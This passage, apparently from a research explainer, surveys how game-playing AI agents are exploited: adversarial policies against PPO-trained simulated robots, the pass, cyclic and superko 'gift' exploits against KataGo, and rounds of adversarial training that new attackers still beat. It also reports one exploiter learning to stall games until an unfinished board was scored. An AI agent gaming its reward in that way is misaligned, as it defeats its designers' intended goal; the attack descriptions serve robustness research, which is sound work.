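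A win rate obtained this way is a lower bound. The exploiter plays by the rules, so it is one of the opponents over which the best response is the maximum:

$$\text{winnings of the exploiter} \;\le\; \text{winnings of the best response}.$$

Suppose an exploiter trained against the 50/30/20 agent ends up playing paper 60% of the time and the other two actions 20% each. It earns 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 per round. Apart from sampling noise in the measured earnings, that proves the agent's exploitability is at least 0.12, though the true figure is 0.3. If the exploiter instead got stuck on rock, it would lose 0.1 per round, and the researcher would learn nothing about the agent, because an exploiter that fails may simply have trained badly.

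*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes an exploiter called *local best response*, which doesn't learn. It uses the target's strategy to calculate how likely the target is to hold each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, on the crude assumption that nobody bets again afterwards.

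One of Lisý and Bowling's targets kept track of its cards exactly but was designed around only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. When the exploiter used the same four options, it lost 0.536 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). A full best response with those options would have won only 0.09, so the target looked nearly unexploitable. Lisý and Bowling then gave the exploiter 56 options, including many bet sizes for which the target had no prepared reply, and had it bet only in the last two rounds. It won 2.4 big blinds per hand, whereas the target would have lost only 0.75 per hand by folding every time.

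More options do not guarantee a better exploiter. Against an older bot, the version with 56 options won 5.1 big blinds per hand when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet, but only 0.6 when it could bet from the start, because the greedy rule placed large bets too early. The bot was the same in both tests, so the eightfold difference in its measured weakness came entirely from how well the exploiter played.

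### Checking the exploiter

Timbers and colleagues propose *approximate best response*, a general-purpose exploiter that learns from a tree search, as AlphaZero does, but starts the search from sampled hidden situations, such as the opponent's cards, in proportion to their probability given the target's policy. In forms of Liar's Dice and Leduc poker small enough to compute the true value exactly, the neural-network version recovered between 86% and 97% of it.

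In a larger poker game with simplified betting, Timbers and colleagues compared the learned exploiter with local best response against simple strategies whose exploitability they could work out by hand. Against a player that always calls, the learned exploiter found 69% of the available winnings and local best response found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned exploiter found 99% and local best response found 65%. Each exploiter did much worse than the other against one of the players, which is a reason to try more than one.

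Both exploiters use the target's action probabilities, which an unknown opponent couldn't see. A PPO exploiter only needs to play the frozen agent many times. Both approaches measure what an opponent could achieve with unusual access to the agent or practice against it, and an ordinary new opponent may do far less harm.

Researchers currently train several exploiters and keep the best result. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a self-play method for games with hidden information, reports the maximum over ten PPO exploiters that differ only in their random seeds. Each trains for 3,000 steps, a tenth as many as the most-trained agent under test, on the grounds that beating a fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which covers games with very large numbers of agents, takes the best result from three different learning methods. In its tests,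 the weaker two recovered at least 94% of what the strongest found. This agreement is reassuring, but three learners that all start from random play could miss the same weakness.

*NashDreamer* also includes a simple check for a failed search. A copy of the agent is a possible opponent, so a true best response must do at least as well as the copy. If a trained exploiter does worse, the search has failed, and its result doesn't count as evidence that the agent is robust. In a symmetric zero-sum game the copy averages 0, so any exploiter that loses on average fails the check. Passing is only weak evidence that the search succeeded, because the copy is usually a poor exploiter.

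A chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues shows that an exploiter's failure to beat an agent can be misleading. Their exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero-style program that had trained for 50,000 batches of positions, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Those later versions were still beatable, since the program could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 of its strength settings but at no higher level. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter, which started from random play, never won a game and so had no successes to learn from. They suggest starting it from a network that has already learned chess by self-play.

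### How hard was the weakness to find?

In games such as chess and Go, exploitability can be too coarse a measure to be useful. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The first is obviously the better player, but if both are deterministic, an opponent who knows the right moves beats either one every time, so both are as exploitable as possible.

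They propose a second measure, the amount of training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. An agent that an exploiter can learn to beat in an hour on one computer is in more danger from unknown opponents than one that takes weeks to beat on a large cluster. In their Go experiments, the exploiter took significantly longer to find a winning method when the target searched more continuations before each move, but it always found one.

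*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies a related idea to Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, one exploiter at a time trained against two frozen copies of Solly. The exploiters earned about 1.0 units per round against copies from early in training, after 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against later copies. This is good evidence that Solly became harder for that kind of exploiter to beat, but it doesn't show how much a stronger exploiter would win from the later copies.

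The measurements take a lot of computation in large games. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day per experiment. Even in the small game of Leduc poker, their method took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation took 30 microseconds, so the method is useful only when the exact calculation is infeasible.

The amount of training needed also depends as much on the attacker's method as on the agent, so a better method can suddenly lower it. It also measures only how hard it is to discover a winning strategy. Once someone has found and described one, the next opponent may need no training.

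### What ratings and match records miss

Many projects report an Elo rating instead, as chess federations do for human players. The system gives each player a number $R$ and predicts that A beats B with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After each game, the loser gives the winner points, and gives more if the result was unexpected. A lead of 191 points corresponds to a win rate of 75%.

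One number per player can't represent a cycle. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove a further problem: when the true win rates don't fit the formula, the ratings depend on who plays whom, however many games take place. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 75% of the time. The ratings settle around these values:

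| Pairs that play | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | +191 | 0 | −191 |
| B–C and C–A | −191 | +191 | 0 |
| C–A and A–B | 0 | −191 | +191 |
| All pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any of the three can rank first, depending on the schedule. On the first schedule, the ratings predict that A will beat C 90% of the time, but A would win only 25%.

Elo can mislead even without cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a kind of game with three players in which the first narrowly beats both of the others, while the second beats the third by a wide margin. Suppose the first wins 55% of its games against each opponent, and the second wins 95% against the third. If all pairs play equally often, the second player wins 70% of its games overall, against the first player's 55%, and gets the highest rating. A designer worried about unknown opponents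 would want the first player, because neither of the others beats it on average. The second is rated higher only because it wins more often against the weakest player.

Direct matches between two agents have the same defect. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker with A2C, an older policy-gradient method, and matched it against a near-perfect equilibrium strategy. The agent lost 0.72 chips per game. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 chips per game, slightly more than a best response to a random player would win. The equilibrium strategy won only 30% of what a best response would have won because it isn't designed to exploit particular opponents, so most of the agent's weakness went undetected.

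The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition looked almost equal, with less than 0.024 big blinds per hand between them. Lisý and Bowling found that the second- and third-placed programs would each lose more than 3 big blinds per hand to local best response. The third-placed program had lost to the second-placed one in direct play but lost less to local best response. Both figures are lower bounds on what the programs could lose, so they don't prove that the third-placed program was safer. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a later poker program, reports that in limit hold'em, where researchers can calculate exploitability, a program's exploitability has no discernible relationship with its results in direct play.

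Tests against a fixed set of opponents can also reward a brittle agent for exploiting those opponents' particular flaws. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this and uses exact exploitability to guard against it.

### What 300 wins without a loss are worth

A long unbeaten record still gives some information about an agent's loss rate. Suppose an agent has won 300 games out of 300. If its true loss rate were 1%, the probability of such a record would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%, so with 95% confidence the loss rate is below about 1%. Medical researchers use the same method in drug trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of $n$ patients has a given side effect, the upper limit on its probability is about $3/n$.

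The calculation assumes that the 300 games are independent and that future opponents come from the same source as past ones. If the 300 opponents were random visitors to a website, the limit applies to the next random visitor, but not to someone who has studied the agent's games for a month. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 knows a trick that always beats the agent, and the agent never loses to anyone else. The chance that it gets through 300 games without a loss is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%. Its loss rate is 0.1% against random visitors but 100% against the people who know the trick. If they publish it, the 300 games no longer represent the opponents the agent will meet.

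Repeated games against the same people also provide less evidence than the number of games suggests. If ten opponents play 30 games each and none wins any, the sample is still only ten opponents. As many as 26% of such people might still be able to beat the agent, since at that share ten opponents would all fail with probability $0.74^{10}$, or about 5%. Similarly, if ten exploiter training runs with different random seeds all fail, as many as 26% of further runs with the same method and budget could still succeed. The ten failures put no limit on what a different method would find.

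## What happens when an opponent is trained to beat one particular agent?

An opponent trained to beat one particular agent often wins, and it can win with play that would lose to a beginner. Two experiments show this, one on simulated robots and one on a Go program far stronger than any human.

### Winning from the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained with PPO. Those robots had practised against random older versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze them and trained exploiters for 20 million steps each, less than 3% as many. The exploiters also learned with PPO, and each took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could play against the target as often as they liked but had no access to its network. They faced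 the targets in four games:

- **Kick and Defend:** a penalty shootout, with the target as kicker and the exploiter as goalkeeper.
- **You Shall Not Pass:** the target tries to run across a finish line, and the exploiter tries to block it.
- **Sumo Humans:** two humanoids wrestle, and one wins by staying upright after the other has fallen.
- **Sumo Ants:** the same contest between four-legged robots.

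In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker from the original self-play training stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the exploiter stopped it in 86%. The exploiter never stood up. It crumpled to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The runner and its training partner had not reached a Nash equilibrium, since a different blocker could do much better against the same runner. In Kick and Defend, the exploiter also won without standing up or touching the kicker.

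The attack did not work against every target. A sumo wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the exploiter in Sumo Humans learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three targets fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The exploiter won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, fewer than ordinary opponents did. In Sumo Ants, the exploiters performed poorly. Gleave and colleagues suspect that targets are more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of what they observe. A humanoid opponent's joint positions take up 24 of the numbers a target observes, and an ant's take up 15. But the two bodies differ in other ways, and the four-legged ant is presumably harder to topple, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

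To check whether the targets would lose to any unfamiliar opponent, Gleave and colleagues tried one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so an odd opponent wasn't enough to make the runner fall. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, which suggests those kickers were not very good to begin with.

### Hiding the opponent from the target

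In the most informative test, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Exploiter | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent's position made it worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the exploiter. The exploiter therefore won because seeing its body led the runner's network to choose bad actions, not because it obstructed the runner. Extra information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, which can ignore whatever doesn't help. But the runner had learned to use its opponent's position in games against upright, active blockers, and what it learned made it play worse against an opponent lying on the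 floor.

The table also shows that which runner is better depends on the blocker it meets. This kind of reversal makes a game non-transitive. It surprised Gleave and colleagues because the real sports seem transitive: a professional footballer or sumo wrestler reliably beats an amateur.

### Training the target against its exploiter

An obvious fix is to train the target against the opponent that beats it. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, again for 20 million steps. When the runner trained only against the exploiter, the exploiter's win rate fell from more than 86% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. When each training game used either the exploiter or the ordinary blocker at random, the runner kept most of that skill, though the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from just under half to 57%.

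Gleave and colleagues then froze each repaired runner and trained a new exploiter against it. The new exploiters won at least as often as the original had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first exploiter had won without contact. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, later took this as a sign that the repaired runners were meaningfully more robust. It is some progress, since an opponent now had to interfere physically to win. But the worst-case win rate against the runners, which is what exploitability measures, had not fallen.

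### Practising against a frozen copy of KataGo

These robots were far from perfect players, so a truly strong agent might not have the same weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero.

Wang and colleagues started the exploiter from a random network and had it play frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. A random network would lose every game against the full program, so training began against early, weak versions. The exploiter moved on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold, initially 50%. Later opponents searched more positions before each move.

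The exploiter also used a tree search. An ordinary self-play search uses the player's own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of the player. Against KataGo, it would miss the best opportunities. For example, it would reject a trap that works only if KataGo overlooks a simple defence, because it assumes a sensible reply. Wang and colleagues therefore had the exploiter sample a reply from KataGo's own network at each of KataGo's turns in the search. The exploiter had to be able to run that network on any position, but it couldn't read the network's parameters.

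This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also ran KataGo's full search inside the exploiter's search. This predicts KataGo's moves better, but it multiplies the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

### The pass exploit

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

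The first exploiter took one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were lost and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in these games score the board as it stands, so the stray stones kept KataGo from scoring that area. KataGo passed too early, the exploiter passed in reply, and the game ended with the exploiter ahead.

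The exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which plays at the level of a weak professional. Training the exploiter took only 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

Wang and colleagues argue that this is more than a technicality, because KataGo had trained under these rules and they had configured it to use them. But the weakness was easy to remove. The exploiter could no longer win once KataGo examined at least 32 positions per move. They also wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the exploiter then lost all 1,000 of its games.

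### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on KataGo with this rule in place, and a new exploiter found a much deeper weakness. To follow it, one needs the rule for capturing. Stones never move, but neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. The exploit goes as follows:

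1. The exploiter places a small group of stones that looks hopeless.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The exploiter slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo builds a large lead elsewhere.
4. The exploiter fills the ring's last liberties and captures the entire ring, which is usually enough to win the game.

The plan is slow and easy to see. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The exploiter began to surround the ring at about move 74, and KataGo could have saved it at any time until move 189. The expert judged that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

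David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network may count the same liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. The network judges a group by passing information from stone to stone, and in a ring the information may travel all the way round without any sign that it has returned to its starting point. A ring with three liberties might then look as safe as a group with six or nine. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. The best moves and the likely winner stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This ties the error to the ring shape but doesn't prove that double counting causes it.

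The exploiter examined 600 positions per move in all of these matches:

| Version of KataGo | Positions KataGo examined per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | none (no search) | 100% | 1,048 |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

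At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helps, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each covers only 50 games. No practical amount of search removes the weakness. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo still had a winning move and let it examine a billion continuations. It chose a losing move in all five.

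The winner tends to win by a large margin. In the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, a page of the project's website, the exploiter beat the 10-million setting by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost to it by 127.5 and 282.5. The exploiter gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses heavily if KataGo escapes.

Training the cyclic exploiter took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 such days, so the exploiter used no more than 14% as much compute. An earlier version of the exploiter, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the 4,096 setting. A research group could therefore find the exploit, but doing so took far more compute than a hobbyist with one machine would have.

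### Beating the exploiter, and copying it

Wang and colleagues showed that their exploiters beat KataGo without being better at Go overall. A Go novice on their team beat the cyclic exploiter by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass exploiter by more than 250 points in both games. The cyclic exploiter also played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, which ranked it at about the level of a novice. However, its search still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which was a poor model of the people it faced. Even so, the results form a cycle in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the exploiter.

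The cyclic exploiter had trained only against KataGo, and its search kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it played other programs. It still won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. Even these few wins are evidence that the two programs share KataGo's flaw. Wang, the novice in the test above, points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250 in the world, and the exploiter is far weaker than that.

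People could use the trick far more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then played without computer help. According to *Human games*, the project's record of these matches, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a customised KataGo that the team did not help run. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat this bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Against Leela Zero searching 4,096 positions per move, Pelrine won 6 of 9 games.

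*Vision transformer*, another page of the project's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as further programs that lose to cyclic attacks. All of these programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It played just below superhuman strength and was still vulnerable. The shared weakness may therefore come from the training rather than the type of network. Later defences of KataGo stopped the known exploiters, but *Beyond the Board* reports that new ones still won.

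### Is unlimited practice against a frozen agent fair?

The cyclic exploiter played about a million training games against opponents that never learned from a loss. No human champion faces an opponent trained this way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* imagines playing a Go champion many times and resetting the champion's memory after each game. Perhaps people have such weaknesses too, and nobody finds them because people remember and adapt.

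Even if that is so, the agents are no safer, because designers usually freeze an agent before releasing it. Gleave and colleagues add that this is standard practice in safety-critical systems, because an agent that kept learning could develop new faults after inspection. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it in private for as long as they like.

The exploiter's training also needs to happen only once. Pelrine's opponent on KGS had not taken part in that training, and Pelrine did not need its network's outputs or many games against it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open program and then use it against a closed one. Keeping an agent private therefore protects it less than the objection suggests, at least where similar agents are public.

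The objection is right about ordinary opponents. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. The 97% win rate therefore shows what a determined attacker, or someone who has learned from one, can achieve.

### From KataGo to PPO agents

KataGo doesn't use PPO, so the figures from Go can't serve as estimates for a PPO agent. The ring is a feature of Go, and there is no reason to expect the same mistake from an agent that plays a fighting game or a card game. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

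The likely cause of KataGo's weakness also applies to PPO agents. Rings of stones are rare in normal play, so KataGo's self-play games did little to correct how it evaluated them. A PPO agent's self-play games leave similar gaps in its training. PPO agents also often play without search, which is when KataGo was most vulnerable.

Gleave and colleagues tested PPO directly, but on robots of modest skill, while Wang and colleagues tested a superhuman agent that had learned by other means. Neither experiment shows a superhuman PPO agent losing to an exploiter. More recent tests have added PPO agents in richer games, and most of them lost badly:

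- **Pokémon battles.** Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, trained agents with PPO for the game's official two-against-two format. Exploiters won about 100% of games against all four of the frozen agents tested, after 3 million steps of training. The project's methods had also produced an agent that beat a professional player, though only in a restricted setting with a single team.
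- **Street Fighter II.** *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis that follows the same protocol as Li and colleagues, reports that PPO exploiters had a success rate of at least 91% against agents trained with independent PPO, in which each player learns separately. An agent that had trained only in the single-player game was easier to exploit than almost all of those that had trained against a learning opponent.
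- **Footsies.** McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, used a stripped-down fighting game in which attacks, blocks and movement counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. They trained agents with four methods, five times each, and then trained three PPO exploiters against every agent. The agents rarely won against their exploiters, whichever method had produced them, though some games ended in draws.

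In Footsies too, direct matches were a poor guide to exploitability. Agents trained with EMAgnet, a method that pulls the policy towards a running average of its own past parameters, beat both versions of PPO on average, but the exploiters trained against EMAgnet agents consistently scored the highest. This is weak evidence that EMAgnet is more exploitable, because McDonald and colleagues had tuned the methods only lightly and the difference in exploitability between EMAgnet and PPO was not statistically significant.

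Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, is a partial exception, since exploiters earned less from it as its self-play training went on. They did about equally well from every seat at the table. But *Beyond Reasoning* reports that these exploiters were small networks trained for 1 million steps each. KataGo would also have looked safe against an exploiter with little training, because the cyclic exploiter won almost no games against the 4,096 setting for roughly the first half of its training.

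## Does training an agent against its attackers make it safe from new ones?

Training an agent against a known attacker usually stops that attacker, but in Go it has not stopped new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the cyclic exploit: practice from attack positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three.

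Go should be one of the easier games in which to defend an agent. The programs are already far stronger than people, an attacker can only choose among legal moves, and in a zero-sum game nothing forces a designer to give up ordinary strength for safety. The defenders also knew about the cyclic exploit, which a person can learn to stop from a short explanation.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Tseng and colleagues judge the defences by three standards. An agent is *human-robust* if it doesn't make game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid. Suppose an observer who knows how the game will unfold can choose a few of the agent's moves for a person of ordinary skill to play instead, without telling them what is coming. The agent fails if that person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo fails against the cyclic exploit because almost any amateur would capture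 the small group inside the ring while there was still time.

*Training-compute robustness* is the price of a successful attack, close to what Timbers and colleagues proposed to measure. Let $C(\sigma)$ be the computation needed to train an exploiter $\sigma$, which may use no more computation per move than the agent $\pi$. Then

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\sigma}\,\{\,C(\sigma) : \sigma \text{ wins at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games against } \pi\,\}.$$

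Any successful attack gives an upper limit on $R_p$. For $p = 0.5$, $R_p$ can't exceed the resources used to train the agent, because an attacker could repeat that training and get an equally strong opponent.

*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the agent's results against an exploiter improve when the agent uses more computation per move. KataGo uses the extra computation to examine more positions. The baseline is the extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

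### Practice from attack positions

KataGo's developers had started the first defence themselves in December 2022, when they began 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic exploit. They raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring positions. This defence needs few games, but someone has to understand the attack well enough to write the positions.

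Adversarial training reduced the original exploiter's win rate to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that exploiter against the defended network, using 8% as much compute as the defence had taken. Its win rate rose to 92% with only a slight variant of its old strategy.

KataGo's developers continued to train it, adding positions from two newer exploiters in February 2024. One was a cyclic exploiter tuned to the December 2023 network. With KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, this exploiter's win rate dropped from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then introduced another cyclic exploiter, which builds a bigger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May network even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

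This exploiter took 293 GPU-days of new training (days of work on one V100 graphics processor), under 1% of the roughly 41,500 that KataGo's network took. It needed so little because training only had to adapt an earlier cyclic exploiter. With the inherited training included, the total is 9% of KataGo's. The smaller percentage is the relevant one for an attacker who can download a published exploiter.

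### The gift exploit

The developers had also added positions from the other exploiter, which had found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues had trained it from an early version of the cyclic exploiter that had not yet discovered the ring, to encourage it to find a different weakness. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when that network searched 512 positions per move, although the network is already superhuman at 64.

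The trick depends on Go's *superko* rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board:

1. The exploiter leaves some groups in KataGo's territory that are as good as captured.
2. KataGo, for no good reason, plays a move that lets the exploiter take two stones.
3. The exploiter takes them. KataGo would normally take one stone back, and the exploiter's group would still be lost.
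4. Taking that stone back would repeat an earlier position, so the rule forbids it. The exploiter uses the spare move to make its group safe.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It made its first serious mistake at move 344 but still seemed to be ahead. At move 366 it made the same mistake on the other side of the board and lost its lead.

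KataGo's network receives the superko rule as an input, along with a list of the moves it forbids. David Wu, KataGo's creator, found that the network's outputs in these positions didn't change when the superko rule did. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from similar shapes in normal games, where the stones were played in a different order and the gift does no harm. Positions where the choice of superko rule matters are extremely rare. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misevaluated the exploiter's positions, so the flaw had probably gone unnoticed for a long time.

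The attack needed some human intervention. At one stage, 59% of the exploiter's training games were reaching the move limit, because it had learned to drag games out until the program scored an unfinished board. The researchers counted those games as losses, then as worse than losses, and the stalling stopped. Compute figures leave out this work, so they make attacks look somewhat easier than they are.

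### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair leaves other attacks open, a designer can try to automate the search for them. Tseng and colleagues started with a KataGo network from before the first defence and ran nine rounds of training, each with two steps. First they trained the network, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. When its win rate stopped improving, they froze the network and trained the exploiter to beat it.

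The nine defence steps took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attack steps took 5,114, about 18 times as many. With enough search, each new network quickly learned to beat the latest exploiter in more than 95% of games. It also beat the earlier exploiters, whose games were still in its training data. It rarely won every game, although the exploiters were weak players by ordinary standards. The training reduced general strength only slightly, with the original network winning 66% of games against the final one at 4,096 positions per move.

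The last exploiter, which no network had trained against, won 42% of games against the final network when that network searched 65,536 positions per move. It also used a ring, but around a small diamond of four stones.

A new attacker wouldn't have taken part in the nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new exploiter only against the final network. It won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Its version of the ring relies on *bamboo joints*, shapes in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. These are normally secure, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner connects at the other. The exploiter gets KataGo to build a ring containing several such joints, surrounds it, and threatens to cut one. KataGo connects, which uses up the space the ring needed to survive, and loses every stone in it. KataGo could instead have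 captured one of the many stones that the exploiter had left open to capture.

A second new exploiter passes for several moves at the start, then builds a fairly conventional ring. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, notes that changing one of KataGo's default settings defeats this exploiter. The researchers expect that training with the other setting would have produced a different exploiter.

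### When the attacker gets stuck

In rounds five, six and eight, the exploiters did poorly against the networks they had trained to beat, but the exploiter from round nine beat all of those networks. The earlier exploiters had probably failed to improve on a poor version of the attack. Someone who stopped the experiment before round nine might have wrongly concluded that the defence was working.

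*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a related problem outside Go, with attackers that distort what an agent observes instead of playing against it. The researchers trained six defences and tested them with 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. They listed the strongest 5% of settings against each defence, and the lists had little in common. An attacker tuned against one defence may therefore make another look safer than it is. A fair test needs attackers tuned to the agent being tested. In Go, the original exploiter's 0% win rate would have been badly misleading.

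### Replacing the network

The third defence was the transformer program, which the researchers built to test whether convolutional networks caused the cyclic weakness. It trained for 563 GPU-days. Searching 65,536 positions per move, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after a notoriously difficult opening, which KataGo had also misplayed until its developers manually added positions from it to the training. The transformer's training didn't include those positions. For the rematch, the researchers asked the professional to avoid that opening, and the program won.

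The original cyclic exploiter, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it when the transformer searched 512 positions per move. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, the exploiter won 78% when the transformer searched 65,536. The fine-tuning alone took almost three-quarters as much compute as training the transformer. The fine-tuned exploiter also beat a small convolutional program that the team had trained for comparison, so it wasn't relying on a quirk of transformers.

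The researchers also built a ring position on an 11×11 board in which Black is winning. At 512 positions per move, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, it gave White 1.7%, which is about right. The whole ring should be easy to see on a board this small, so limited range alone is unlikely to explain the error.

Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would be robust. They cite work on a transformer-convolutional hybrid that was more robust than a convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable. In their own runs, longer training made both the transformer and the convolutional program stronger players but also more vulnerable to the original exploiter.

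### Why one lesson does not cover the next ring

Wu's explanation starts with the many kinds of ring. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected. It may enclose a safe space of its own, called an eye, and the size of the eye changes the tactics. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be in a race to capture a group outside it, each group may have more or fewer liberties, and there can be a ring within the ring. Even six such features with three options each would give $3^6 = 729$ kinds, and nine rounds that each taught one kind would cover about 1% of them.

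Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, and KataGo handles them well. Wu argues that self-play produces those fights all the time, whereas rings are rare, and what the network learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over to rings well enough. Many flaws remain, some in positions that people find simple. An exploiter finds one or two of them more or less by accident. Once it is winning, its training doesn't reward it for finding others, so the defender practises only against attacks on the flaws it has already found.

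The attacks fit this account. The exploiter tuned to the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Across the nine rounds, the exploiters changed the size of the ring, its place on the board and the stones inside it. A person who can stop one version can stop almost all of them, but each change was enough to beat a network that had just learned to handle the previous version.

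The transformer's failure is evidence against convolution being the cause, but it doesn't affect the argument about missing practice. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a player whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. None of these experiments changes the self-play process, so they can't confirm that it is the cause.

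### What more search buys

The defences made some attacks harder, mainly when the defended program also searched a lot. The last column of the table below gives the exploiter's training compute, including any training it inherited, as a share of its target's.

| Target | Exploiter | Win rate with less search by the target | Win rate with more search by the target | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
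| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | tuned cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | bigger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | last of the nine | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
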